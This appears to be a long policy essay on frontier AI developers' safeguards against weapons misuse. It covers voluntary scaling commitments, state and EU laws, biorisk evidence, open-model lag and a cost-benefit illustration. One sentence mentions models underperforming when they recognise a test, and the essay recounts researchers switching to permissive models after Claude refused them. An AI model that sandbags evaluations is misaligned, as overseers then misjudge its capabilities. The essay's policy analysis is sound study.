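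The strength of the collective-action argument depends on what competitors can offer. When Anthropic banned the group working on chikungunya, the group used other companies' more permissive models for the questions Claude would refuse. If rival models are about as capable, a pause by one company removes very little of the danger. But if only one company has a model that can replace a world-leading weapons specialist, withholding it would deny attackers that capability at least until a competitor caught up, which would give governments time to prepare.

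Anthropic accepts part of this reasoning. In an appendix on competitors, it promises to delay development and release as needed if it has or will soon have a "highly capable" model and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. The promise ends when Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. If all its competitors with such models have strong safeguards, Anthropic promises to match or exceed those safeguards, and to delay until it does.

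However, both promises depend on a model being highly capable, which Anthropic defines as having crossed its threshold for automated AI research. A model that couldn't automate that research could cross the CB-2 weapons threshold well ahead of every competitor without triggering either promise. Anthropic says it would strongly consider a pause in other cases too, which leaves the decision to its management at the time.

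A third promise does apply to weapons. If a competitor introduces a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it. A more accurate biology classifier might qualify. Anthropic does not promise to hold back a model in the meantime.

thezvi points out that the appendix leaves out the most likely situation, in which Anthropic has a strong competitor with worse safeguards and no significant lead. He presumes that the company would go ahead.

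### Was it a broken promise?

thezvi thinks so, and argues that people relied on the old commitments when making important decisions. He also objects that the new policy contains no check a model must pass before release. Anthropic promises to make strong arguments for safety but decides for itself whether an argument is strong enough, and a company can always find an argument that convinces it if the release matters enough. The company has also dropped the preparations that would keep it able to pause, which he fears will stop it from even considering one.

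Williams and Freund were critical at first but became more favourable. They had already thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause, and they accept that the collective-action problem is real. In their view, the company could have kept the pledge and fallen behind if it had to pause, kept it and used the exception, or dropped it openly. Using the exception would have given Anthropic a reason to play down the risk its models added. They prefer dropping the pledge openly, and think the new Risk Reports partly make up for its loss because Anthropic must use them to explain why it is going ahead.

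The exception is a good defence against the charge that Anthropic broke the letter of its policy, but it does little to justify how the company presented that policy. Anthropic put the commitment in the opening sentence and the exception in a footnote, and, as Williams and Freund note, it did not correct people who thought the commitment was binding. Someone who took a job there because of the commitment has a reasonable complaint, even if the new policy is more realistic.

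The change may also affect other companies, since many modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's. Williams and Freund worry that some will copy the weaker commitments without adding the new reports. They suggest that Anthropic could have promised minimum staffing or spending for its safety goals, or required Board approval before releasing models above a certain level. Neither commitment would depend on what competitors do, so the collective-action argument doesn't justify omitting them.

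### Similar clauses at OpenAI and Google

In April 2025, OpenAI added its own clause saying that it "may adjust" its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the situation had really changed, publicly admit that it was adjusting them, and judge that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also have to keep its safeguards at a more protective level. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause when it appeared.

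Public notice is the most useful of these conditions, because outsiders can check it. OpenAI itself judges whether it has met the others. The condition on overall risk also gets easier to meet as competitors become less safe, which makes "risk creep" more likely.

Google DeepMind similarly wrote in the February 2025 version of its framework that its adoption of the protocols might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. This condition is vaguer than OpenAI's clause because it doesn't say what Google would have to show or announce first.

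These companies have also tightened their rules voluntarily. In November 2026, OpenAI described new safety reviews before each stage of a model's use. In *People must remain in control of the future*, it said it had paused work on its strongest models in September despite the competitive disadvantage, and called for shared thresholds so that cautious companies would not suffer commercially. The pause lasted 11 days, which shows that a leading developer can withstand a short pause alone but is weak evidence of whether one could withstand a pause of a year.

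Developers need some freedom to revise their policies. OpenAI said in August that its original framework, written largely in 2023, was obsolete for systems that can hack autonomously, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*. A law fixing the 2023 text in place would have preserved its mistakes as well. But the same freedom lets a company remove a good rule when it becomes expensive.

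### Two kinds of legal duty

A law can require a developer to publish a policy and follow it, or it can require the developer to keep the risk below some level. Suppose a developer's policy promises a classifier that blocks questions about biological weapons. If the developer switches the classifier off without changing the policy, it breaks the first kind of law. If it first publishes a revised policy that drops the classifier, it may comply with that law even though the public is less safe. Under the second kind of law, the developer would still have to show that the risk was acceptable after the change.

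California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026, is of the first kind. Its main duties apply to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Each company must write, publish and follow a framework explaining how it sets thresholds, tests for catastrophic risk, chooses safeguards and uses outside assessors.

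SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk includes expert-level help with making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, where a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The definition excludes information only if it is publicly available in much the same form from a source other than a foundation model, the type of general-purpose model these companies build. A developer therefore can't exclude a dangerous answer just because a competitor's chatbot would also give it, which makes the definition stricter than a policy based on marginal risk.

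With each new model, a large developer must publish a summary of its risk assessments and outsiders' role in them. It must also send the state a summary of the catastrophic risks from its internal use of models, normally every three months, and report any critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone's life is in immediate danger. The law protects certain employees who report dangers. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

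Under California law, a company can still weaken its framework, but if the change is material, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The law also forbids false or misleading statements about how the company manages catastrophic risk, so a developer that openly drops a safeguard faces much less legal risk than one that drops it and pretends otherwise.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, resembles California's law in requiring large frontier developers to publish and follow a safety framework. Developers must report a safety incident within 72 hours, and the penalty rises to $3 million for repeated violations. The legislature first passed a version that would have banned releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. That ban was the part closest to a limit on risk itself, but the governor and legislature later agreed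 on amendments that removed it.

Illinois's SB 315 adds annual audits from 2028. How useful they are for managing weapons risk will depend on whether auditors test the safeguards or only check that the company followed its procedures, as Anthropic's current yearly review does.

### How far the European rules go

The European Union's AI Act comes closest to the second kind of duty. It applies special rules to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", and presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's figure, has such risk. Companies that provide these models in the EU must test them, secure them against attack, assess and reduce the systemic risks, and report serious incidents.

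The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) sets out how to do this. Signing is voluntary, but companies that don't sign must show in some other way that they comply with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. CBRN is one of four risks that every signatory to that chapter must assess.

Signatories write a safety framework, decide in advance how much risk they will accept, and give the European Commission's AI Office a report on each model when they bring it to market. They may go ahead only if the risk is acceptable. OpenAI accordingly promises in its governance framework not to release a model whose remaining risk is too high, unless further safeguards reduce it enough. OpenAI also has to record why it considers the risk acceptable and which foreseeable changes could invalidate that reasoning.

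The company proposes the level of risk it will accept, so this is far from a fixed limit like the maximum amount of a toxin allowed in drinking water. But the Commission can challenge the company's reasoning. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand information, order a company to reduce a risk, restrict or withdraw a model, and impose fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It could fine a company with $10 billion in annual revenue up to $300 million, while California's maximum for a single violation is $1 million.

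Giving governments more power also has drawbacks. thezvi distrusts companies that judge their own safety arguments, but calls it a fair objection that a government could use a veto over releases as leverage for other purposes. Anthropic says that outside bodies should ideally decide which developers' safety arguments are adequate. Williams and Freund think Anthropic should push harder for regulation because, by its own account, voluntary promises cannot solve the problem.

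### Why one company may have two policies

OpenAI and Anthropic now keep their legal documents separate from their voluntary policies. OpenAI says its Preparedness Framework includes practices that go beyond the law, while its governance framework sets out how it meets legal requirements. Anthropic has a Frontier Compliance Framework alongside its Responsible Scaling Policy.

The separation lets a company promise more in its voluntary policy without risking a fine each time it falls short. thezvi suspects that legal caution may be why Anthropic calls some of its targets "public goals". But the company can also drop the extra promises without changing its legal document, which is the less demanding of the two and the only one the law enforces.

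The legal documents can also cover more types of weapon than a developer's own policy. California's definition of catastrophic risk and the European Code both include radiological and nuclear weapons, which Anthropic's own policy no longer covers. This coverage can be thin, however, since none of the capability tiers in OpenAI's governance framework names those weapons.

### Promises made to governments

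On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord with President Trump. The accord is voluntary, the Associated Press (2026) reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. The companies agreed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The committee could give directors a regular chance to question a release, but no court can make a company keep its promises. A company that broke them would probably lose some goodwill in Washington, which may matter to firms that want government contracts.

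The United Kingdom is putting £100 million into defences outside the models, through an AI Biosecurity Lab it announced in October. The lab, an independent non-profit, will first work on detecting outbreaks earlier and developing vaccines and treatments faster. According to the government's announcement, reprinted in The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain*, OpenAI will provide £100 million in computing and model credits, and Anthropic up to £100 million in model credits, access and technical support. Google DeepMind will collaborate on research and "look to provide" access to its models.

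These contributions are credits for using models, not cash. A developer that gives away £100 million of credits, valued at customer prices, may spend much less than that on computing. The credits could still be very useful to scientists whom the public safeguards would block. *UK vows 100 mn euros for biosecurity lab* (Reid, 2026) reports that the government also announced more funding for the AI Security Institute. The new lab has no stated role in deciding whether a company may release a model, so it would help society cope with a weakened safeguard but would not stop a company from weakening one.

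The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, among others, have also signed a letter urging the United States to make suppliers of synthetic DNA check every order and customer, according to Hindustan Times. Congress has not passed such a law, which would bind the suppliers rather than AI developers. It would be a useful second safeguard, since a supplier could refuse a dangerous order whichever model the customer had used, but it would do nothing about chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons.

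### Which marks of a standing concern are compulsory

| Mark | European Union, for signatories of the Code | California |
|---|---|---|
| Written policy | Compulsory | Compulsory, with a review every year |
| Permanent budget and staff | Appropriate staff, money and computing, with no minimum | No requirement |
| Calendar of tests | Tests before release; at least six-monthly updates to reports on the most capable models | No fixed dates; the company must explain how it tests |
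| Named person who can hold a release | Clear responsibilities, but no individual veto | A description of internal governance |
| Regular public reporting | Reports mainly to the AI Office, with public summaries where necessary | A public report with each new model |

The EU and California require a written policy, and New York will from January. European law goes furthest in requiring testing, and California's goes furthest in requiring disclosure to the public. Only the European Code covers resources, and a company could meet that requirement with a small team if the Commission accepted the team as large enough.

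None of these three laws requires a company to name someone who can stop a release against the chief executive's wishes, so it could obey them all and still leave the final decision to its chief executive, as OpenAI does. Anthropic could also remove its Responsible Scaling Officer's role in approving releases by changing its own policy, if its Board agreed. European regulators can restrict a model, but they would probably act only after its launch, when a dangerous model may already have been in use for weeks.

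## Is it too early to build permanent institutions around this risk?

People who call these arrangements premature often combine three separate claims: that the risk is small, that nobody has measured it, and that permanent structures are the wrong response to an unmeasured risk. Each claim needs different support. A town that has never surveyed its river doesn't know its flood risk, but that is no reason to think the risk is small. Whether the town should build a dam before the survey depends on what the dam costs, how long the survey takes, and whether the town could remove the dam later.

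### What the early trials can and cannot show

At the end of 2024, *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues) reviewed the published evidence and found four studies in which people tried to plan a biological attack with a chatbot. In the first, groups of students without scientific training used several chatbots. The researchers concluded that such models would make dangerous pathogens widely accessible, but they had not tested how far the students would have got with a search engine. The other three studies made that comparison, and none clearly found a significant benefit from the models.

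Peppin and colleagues also argued that finding information is only an early step towards an attack, and that no study had linked better information to success at the later steps. They called biological harm from AI "a future risk rather than an immediate threat". They did not claim that the risk would stay small, and wrote that dismissing it would be "irresponsible". Their paper therefore mainly supports the claim that nobody had measured the risk. It also supports the claim that the risk was small, but only for the models of 2024. Four of the 13 authors worked for the AI companies Cohere and Mistral AI, which would have to pay for any compulsory tests, but most were academics or independent researchers.

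Supporters of early action reply that by the time researchers publish a study of a model, a better one has often replaced it. The trials in the review used models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3. Five months after the review appeared, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3. By April 2026, GPT-5.5 scored about 32 points more than the original GPT-4 on Epoch AI's capabilities index, roughly four times its lead over GPT-5. Guerra (2026), in *Newly created viruses are a warning*, argues that governments and companies should build several layers of defence before AI's usefulness for biological weapons becomes undeniable or somebody demonstrates it in an attack.

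The reply is correct about old trials, but it doesn't show that newer models are dangerous. Also, if a developer can dismiss every reassuring result as out of date, no result will ever lead it to remove a safeguard. A developer could avoid this by announcing before a trial which results would lead it to relax its rules and which later models those results would cover.

The evidence has not all moved in one direction since 2024, either. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, a paper from July 2026, describes the benefit of models in biology as large for finding information and substantial for design work. For carrying out a whole project, it describes the benefit as low and uncertain, and not steadily rising from one model to the next. Some of that uncertainty may arise because a model that recognises a test may do worse in it than it could.

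Some scientists still think the present risk is small. In September 2026 Drew Endy, a synthetic biologist at Stanford University, called the net effect of models such as Claude on today's biosecurity risk "relatively limited", according to Enikos' Greek account of a *New York Times* analysis. He thinks this could change as developers improve models built for biological research. His view is compatible with starting to test now, but it gives less support to broad restrictions on general chatbots.

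The early and later trials are also less independent than they look. The same contractor, Gryphon Scientific, took part in all three studies that compared chatbots with the internet. Deloitte bought Gryphon in April 2024 and later graded the plans in the Anthropic trial that found a much larger effect. A change of contractor is therefore unlikely to explain the change in results, but any weakness in the shared approach could affect both sets.

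### Skills that are hard to write down

Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies biological weapons programmes at George Mason University, argues that information was never the main obstacle to making these weapons. In *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, she points out that people have warned since the 1980s that new technologies would let untrained people do what only experts could do before. They have said this about synthetic biology, DNA synthesis, the gene-editing method CRISPR and now AI. She thinks the main obstacles are tacit knowledge, the difficulty of combining many stages of work, and the need to adapt written methods to a particular site.

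Her main example is the Soviet anthrax weapon. An institute in Russia designed it and sent detailed instructions and samples to a factory at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan. The factory had trained staff and state funding, but production took five years. The staff couldn't fill the gaps in their knowledge until the designers came to work beside them, and they then had to spend three years adapting the process to their site.

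Ouagrham-Gormley distinguishes between tacit knowledge held by individuals, teams and organisations. Individuals have personal skills, some of which they don't know they have. A team has communal knowledge that no single member fully has, and much of it disappears when the team breaks up. Organisations have habits that help or hinder learning, and secret programmes tend to hinder it because they keep people apart to avoid detection. A chatbot might explain a technique to one person, but it is much harder to see how it would replace a team that has worked together for years.

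Both sides also cite Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that attacked the Tokyo subway with the nerve agent sarin in 1995. The attack killed 14 people and severely injured 50, far fewer than it could have, according to Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*. Sceptics take this as evidence that even a group that has made a chemical weapon can fail to use it as planned. Those who are more worried argue that a motivated group came close to a much greater disaster and fell short partly because it planned poorly, and that models are now good at planning.

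Neither reading is conclusive. Aum's difficulties were partly organisational, as Ouagrham-Gormley would expect, but a model might help with some organisational problems. She uses the case to make a different point, that the threat of a police investigation can lead a group to stop work, move its equipment or destroy material. The subway attack also used a chemical weapon, so it is poor evidence of how hard biological weapons are to produce.

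Brent and McKelvey (2025) give the most direct reply to the argument about tacit knowledge in a RAND paper, *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*. They argue that what people call tacit knowledge is a set of separate abilities, such as choosing between methods and working out why something has failed. They say people can describe many of these abilities in words, and a model that can do the same can pass them on. Their example is a Norwegian ultranationalist who taught himself difficult chemistry and built a bomb. They also questioned three models from 2024 about a demanding laboratory task and judged that the models gave accurate guidance.

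This is a good argument against treating tacit knowledge as a single barrier that nobody can get past, but it is weaker as proof that models remove the barrier. Brent and McKelvey assessed what the models wrote, but nobody followed it in a laboratory. Making an explosive is also different work from growing living organisms. Their evidence has the same delay as the trials they criticise, since they published the final version more than a year after the newest of the three models came out.

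Scientists at SecureBio take a position between the two. *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, which Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak published with four colleagues in October 2026, ranks laboratory skills by how long they take to learn. They estimate that a beginner can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision or weeks without it, that adapting a method to local conditions takes months to years, and that diagnosing a failure nobody has documented takes years. They accept that this last skill, a form of expert judgement, is a real barrier for novices, but think the simplest forms of misuse may not require it.

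In the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, most of the novices grew cells, but very few completed all three core tasks. The trial is only a partial test, but these results fit both Jia and colleagues' claim that novices can learn individual skills quickly and Ouagrham-Gormley's claim that joining the stages together is harder than any one stage. The novices also failed to notice that the models' DNA sequences were incorrect, which supports Ouagrham-Gormley's further point that people need some expertise to judge whether advice is right.

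Her argument therefore works well against the idea that a chatbot could soon enable a complete beginner to make a biological weapon, but it applies much less to people who already have the skills. War on the Rocks' *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses* estimates that tens of thousands of workers have the practical training for this kind of laboratory work. A model would only have to supply knowledge or judgement they lack. Most of the biosecurity experts Transformer interviewed were more worried about skilled people than about novices.

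People with the skill to make a biological weapon are only dangerous if they want to do harm, though. American universities award nearly 10,000 doctorates in biology and biomedical science a year, yet the anthrax letters of 2001, which killed five people, remain the deadliest biological attack in modern US history. In El Destape's *¿La IA puede crear armas biológicas?*, the geneticist François Belloux argues that biological weapons don't appeal to most people who want to do harm, because they are hard to direct and there are easier ways to kill. Amodei counters that people with the motive have rarely had the skill, and that AI could change that. There have been fewer than a couple of dozen biological attacks in all of history, too few to tell whether they have been rare mainly for lack of motive or lack of skill.

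### How much a few months' delay is worth

Even if models do help, one company's safeguards may make little difference when attackers can use somebody else's model. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) argue in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* that to prove open-weight models add risk, a person should identify the threat, say how large it already was and which defences exist, show what the model adds, and state the assumptions behind the claim. They found that a 2023 study of biological risk described the threat clearly but made no comparison with information on the internet.

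People now apply the same reasoning to closed models. If an open model will soon be able to do whatever a closed one does, the closed model's classifiers protect the public only until then. In a May 2026 data release, Epoch AI found that since January the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, and that the gap in its index was 8 points.

The four-month lag is an average across many abilities, and the lag in biology may be different. In October, Epoch put the lag in cyber capability at six to seven months. An analysis on the LessWrong forum, *How far behind are open models?*, suggests that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost half, because open models do relatively worse on private tests. If so, the general lag would be closer to eight months. Epoch's published findings include no comparable estimate for weapons-related biology, which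 is the lag most relevant to this dispute.

The value of such a delay depends on what happens during it. Suppose a closed model gains a dangerous ability today, an open model gains it four months later, and governments need two years to put other defences in place. Without safeguards on the closed model, attackers could use the ability for 24 months before those defences were ready. Perfect safeguards would shorten that period to 20 months, a reduction of one sixth. If the open model took eight months to catch up, the reduction would be one third.

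If governments could finish the other defences in six months, a four-month delay would remove two-thirds of the exposure. If they never build any, the delay only postpones the danger. A short delay is therefore most valuable when someone uses the time to build those defences, so safeguards on models and defences elsewhere make each other more useful. All these figures are upper limits, because real safeguards sometimes fail.

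However, closed models may always keep some lead, because by the time open models catch up with a closed model, its developer usually has a stronger one. The safeguards always cover the most capable models, which matter most if the danger comes from skilled teams trying something new. So the argument about open models is stronger against filters on well-known information than against restrictions on an ability that only the newest model has.

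Supporters also say that today's practice sets a precedent. Some evidence supports this, since written safety frameworks began as voluntary and are now compulsory in California and under the European Code. But closed developers can't make competitors follow their example, and not every company that matters has done so. Zhipu AI, one of the Seoul signatories that METR listed as having no framework, now makes some of the strongest open-weight models.

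When Claude refused to help the chikungunya researchers, they turned to more permissive models, and attackers could easily do the same. One of the three models in Brent and McKelvey's study, Llama 3.1 405B, was open-weight. If their assessment was right, the guidance it gave has been available since 2024 and no developer can withdraw it. The marginal-risk argument shows that safeguards on closed models can't be the main long-term defence against known weapons, but it doesn't show that they are useless before open models catch up.

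### Defences outside the models

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton University, argued in *AI as Normal Technology* that the main approach to catastrophic risks from AI should be resilience, a society's ability to withstand and recover from harm. Their follow-up essay, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, applies this to biology. An attacker still has to get materials, use specialised equipment and apply tacit skill, so governments can intervene at each of those points whether or not the attacker used AI.

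Kapoor and Narayanan suggest screening synthetic DNA orders better, tracking access to dangerous materials, and running exercises in which trusted experts look for gaps in these controls. They compare AI with nuclear weapons, whose control depends on restricting enriched uranium, a physical material that is hard to do without. AI has no equivalent, because the main techniques are widely known. A policy that relies on restricting access to capable models could fail as soon as somebody finds a cheaper way to train them.

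Their other concern is political. They think governments need an especially strong justification for restrictions on AI companies that are precautionary, burden people not responsible for the harm, or bypass the normal lawmaking process. They also expect restrictions to grow, because a government that wanted to keep an ability out of reach would eventually have to control open-weight models and approve each release, and the next powerful technology would lead to the same demands. In the 1990s, the US government restricted the export of encryption software and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer. It later dropped the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and commerce.

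This is a serious argument against government licensing, but it applies less directly to a company that filters its own product. A classifier on Claude doesn't give the government any new power, and customers can go elsewhere. The June 2026 export controls on Fable 5 are much closer to what Kapoor and Narayanan fear, since the government acted without new legislation.

Biosecurity specialists often agree that the most useful measures are outside the models. David Manheim, who founded a research group on long-term risks, told Transformer that "the vast majority" of what people should do to reduce biological risk has nothing to do with AI. War on the Rocks calls DNA synthesis the clearest place to intervene, because most other laboratory supplies are used routinely worldwide and don't reveal what a customer is making.

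War on the Rocks adds that the frontier developers may be restricting the wrong models. The tools that matter most for designing viruses are specialised ones that cost far less to train, and slowing chatbot development would not slow theirs. Peppin and colleagues had also recommended paying more attention to such tools. But Richard Moulange of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience expects that scientists will increasingly give their requests to general AI agents, which will run the specialised tools for them. If he is right, a frontier model could make those tools usable by people who can't operate them now, and safeguards on the frontier model would matter more.

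The usual reply to the case for downstream defences is that governments can pursue them alongside other defences. ScholarPeer's *No Single Safeguard Stops AI-Aided Bioweapons, Analysts Argue* (2026) describes a policy analysis with nine layers of defence. The analysis starts from the premise that governments may be able to stop a lone attacker by cutting off information and materials, but mostly have to deter a state programme.

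The downstream layers, such as DNA screening and outbreak detection, are not yet fully in place, which is another reason to keep the other layers. Transformer reports that an order from President Biden would have required federally funded researchers to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen orders. President Trump replaced it with an order meant to cover other buyers too, but the deadline for the new rules passed without them. His administration also cut the staff of the US health department by nearly a quarter. According to the Belfer Center at Harvard University, screening is still not mandatory across the whole private market, and outbreak detection remains too reactive.

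Kapoor and Narayanan accept that governments have done little for resilience so far. They blame the difficulty of getting many agencies and legislators to act together, which they say makes restrictions on a few AI companies look attractive. That explanation is convincing, but it weakens the case for resilience as a complete alternative to those restrictions, because developers have to decide what to release now based on the defences that already exist.

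The two approaches could still compete for the same scarce specialists and for politicians' attention. A legislator who believes AI companies have the problem under control may see less need for a law on DNA suppliers. But so far, several of the companies' chief executives have publicly supported such a law.

### Immature science, other harms and smaller companies

Critics also worry that institutions will preserve today's ideas about the risk after the science has changed. Peppin and colleagues gave the early example of rules that apply to models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power. A smaller model can outperform a larger one, though, and biological tools need relatively little computing. A developer can also change whether its product counts as a "biological model" by changing the share of biological data in the training set.

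The tests have a similar weakness. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* notes that trials measuring whether models help experts don't follow a standard method and that outsiders can't repeat them. A law that required such a trial today would give official status to one company's choices about participants, tasks and scoring. If researchers later found a better method, companies would have a legal reason to keep using the old one.

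The developers' own policies have mostly been too easy to change, as Anthropic's rewriting of its CB-2 threshold suggests. Figures written into law are harder to revise. California and the European Union limit this problem by letting companies choose their own tests and thresholds for weapons risks, although both use fixed amounts of computing power to decide which companies the main rules cover.

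A permanent institution can also give a company power over science. After Anthropic published its five cases of worrying research, the biologist Kristian Andersen objected that companies like it "can just shut it down" if they think a line of research is dangerous. Wain-Hobson quotes this remark in *Anthropic Park 2* and disagrees, because the researchers in those cases had tried to hide their identities. Andersen's concern is still reasonable for researchers who have hidden nothing. A scientist whose university rejects a project can usually appeal to a committee of other scientists, but a company's classifier offers no similar appeal.

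Outsiders can't judge from public information whether this work takes money away from preventing more common harms, such as fraud or the abuse of children. No developer publishes what it spends on weapons risk, and nobody outside knows whether it would otherwise spend the money on something like preventing fraud or training a larger model. If developers published their budgets for both kinds of work, critics could compare them. A rare catastrophe can deserve more money than a common harm, but only if it is likely enough.

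Safeguards would favour large companies if every developer had to run its own laboratory trial. The trial by Hong and colleagues cost $1.9 million, which is about 0.4 per cent of annual revenue for a company that brings in $500 million, but 19 per cent for one that brings in $10 million. California avoids most of this problem by exempting smaller companies from its main duties. The exemption leaves a gap, however, because a small company can release a capable open-weight model.

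### A comparison with invented figures

A simple calculation with invented figures shows which of these disagreements matters most. Suppose strong safeguards and the tests behind them cost companies and blocked scientists $1 billion a year. Suppose also that a successful attack would do $2 trillion of damage, and that the safeguards prevent a quarter of the extra risk AI models create.

If models add a 1 in 100 chance of such an attack each year, the risk is serious and the safeguards prevent $5 billion of expected damage a year. At 1 in 10,000, the risk is slight and they prevent only $50 million. The safeguards pay for themselves when the added chance is above 1 in 500. Anthropic's highest estimate for new weapons was 400 times its lowest, so the uncertainty about the probability could easily cover both cases.

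Now suppose that nobody knows which case is true, but three years of testing will reveal it. Testing alone costs $100 million a year. The table compares four policies with doing nothing over ten years, in billions of dollars.

| Policy | If the risk is serious | If the risk is slight | Average, with a 10% chance that it is serious | Average, with a 25% chance that it is serious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
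| Permanent safeguards, no review | +40.0 | −9.5 | −4.6 | +2.9 |
| Safeguards now, removed after three years if the risk is slight | +40.0 | −2.9 | +1.4 | +7.9 |
| Tests only for three years, then safeguards if the risk is serious | +27.7 | −0.3 | +2.5 | +6.7 |
| No safeguards and no tests | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the example, it is best to test first and add safeguards later if the chance that the risk is serious is below about 17 per cent. Above that, it is best to have safeguards from the start and review them. Two people who agree on every cost can therefore still disagree about what to do if one puts the chance at 10 per cent and the other at 25.

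Permanent safeguards without a review never do better than safeguards with one, which supports the critics who object to permanence. But doing nothing is worse than testing first in both averages, so the same critics have no case here against permanent testing. Anyone who thinks the risk is unmeasured has a particularly good reason to want the tests, because without them it will still be unmeasured in three years.

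The effectiveness of the safeguards matters almost as much as the size of the risk. If open models catch up so quickly that the safeguards prevent only a twentieth of the extra risk instead of a quarter, they prevent $1 billion of expected damage a year even in the serious case, which only covers their cost. Someone could therefore accept that the risk is serious and still oppose the safeguards, so the open-model argument is more damaging to the case for them than the argument from old trials.

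The example favours reviews by assuming that three years of testing will give a clear answer. The long laboratory trial that Anthropic supported did not give one. The models would also have changed by the time of the review, so a correct answer about the first year's models might be wrong about the third year's. Averaging also counts a small chance of losing $2 trillion the same as a certain loss equal to its expected value. Most people would pay extra to avoid a catastrophe, which is a reason to add safeguards earlier than the table suggests.

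### Review dates, temporary rules and shared testing

A review date is the smallest change a developer could make to its present arrangements. The developer would keep a safeguard but have to publish, by a fixed day, its reasons for continuing, changing or removing it. Anthropic loosened the biology blocks on Fable 5 within about two months without a review date, which shows that a company can correct a rule when customers complain loudly enough. A review date would matter more for a rule that burdens only a few scientists whom nobody hears from.

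Promised reviews are sometimes late, as OpenAI's overdue framework update and the missed US deadline on DNA screening show. Whoever writes the rule therefore has to decide what happens if nobody does the review.

A rule can expire unless somebody renews it, or continue until somebody removes it. In the invented example, letting safeguards lapse when the risk is serious loses $4 billion a year, while keeping them when it is slight wastes $950 million. A rule that continues by default is therefore the better choice if the chance that the risk is serious is above about 19 per cent, and one that expires is better below that. Lapsed safeguards may also be slow to restore, because a company that has dismissed its classifier team could need many months to build another.

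Temporary measures can also become permanent without anyone deciding that they should. Anthropic first applied its ASL-3 protections to Opus 4 as a precaution, then extended them to every model at least as capable. That was reasonable, since Anthropic was less confident about newer models. But a precaution adopted because of uncertainty about one model became standard for its successors, which is how critics expect such measures to grow.

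A shared testing body could run the expensive trials for many developers, publish its method and let other researchers repeat the work. Small developers would not each have to pay for their own trial. The trial by Hong and colleagues came close to this arrangement, since it covered three companies' models. The main disadvantage is that a mistake in the shared method would mislead every company at once, so the body would need outside critics and some competing trials.

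The UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation could do part of this work. Kapoor and Narayanan place voluntary pre-release testing fairly low on their scale of government intervention, and think it could give defenders time to prepare. Making such a body permanent doesn't require permanent restrictions. Its staff would keep their skills and past results from one generation of models to the next, even if the rules changed.

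Kapoor and Narayanan also ask people who want stronger intervention to say where it would stop, for example whether they would ban open-weight models or require approval for every release. A temporary rule is a good place to set those limits. It could specify which model ability it covers, what evidence would end it and which powers it does not grant, so that extending it to open-weight models would require a new decision with its own justification.
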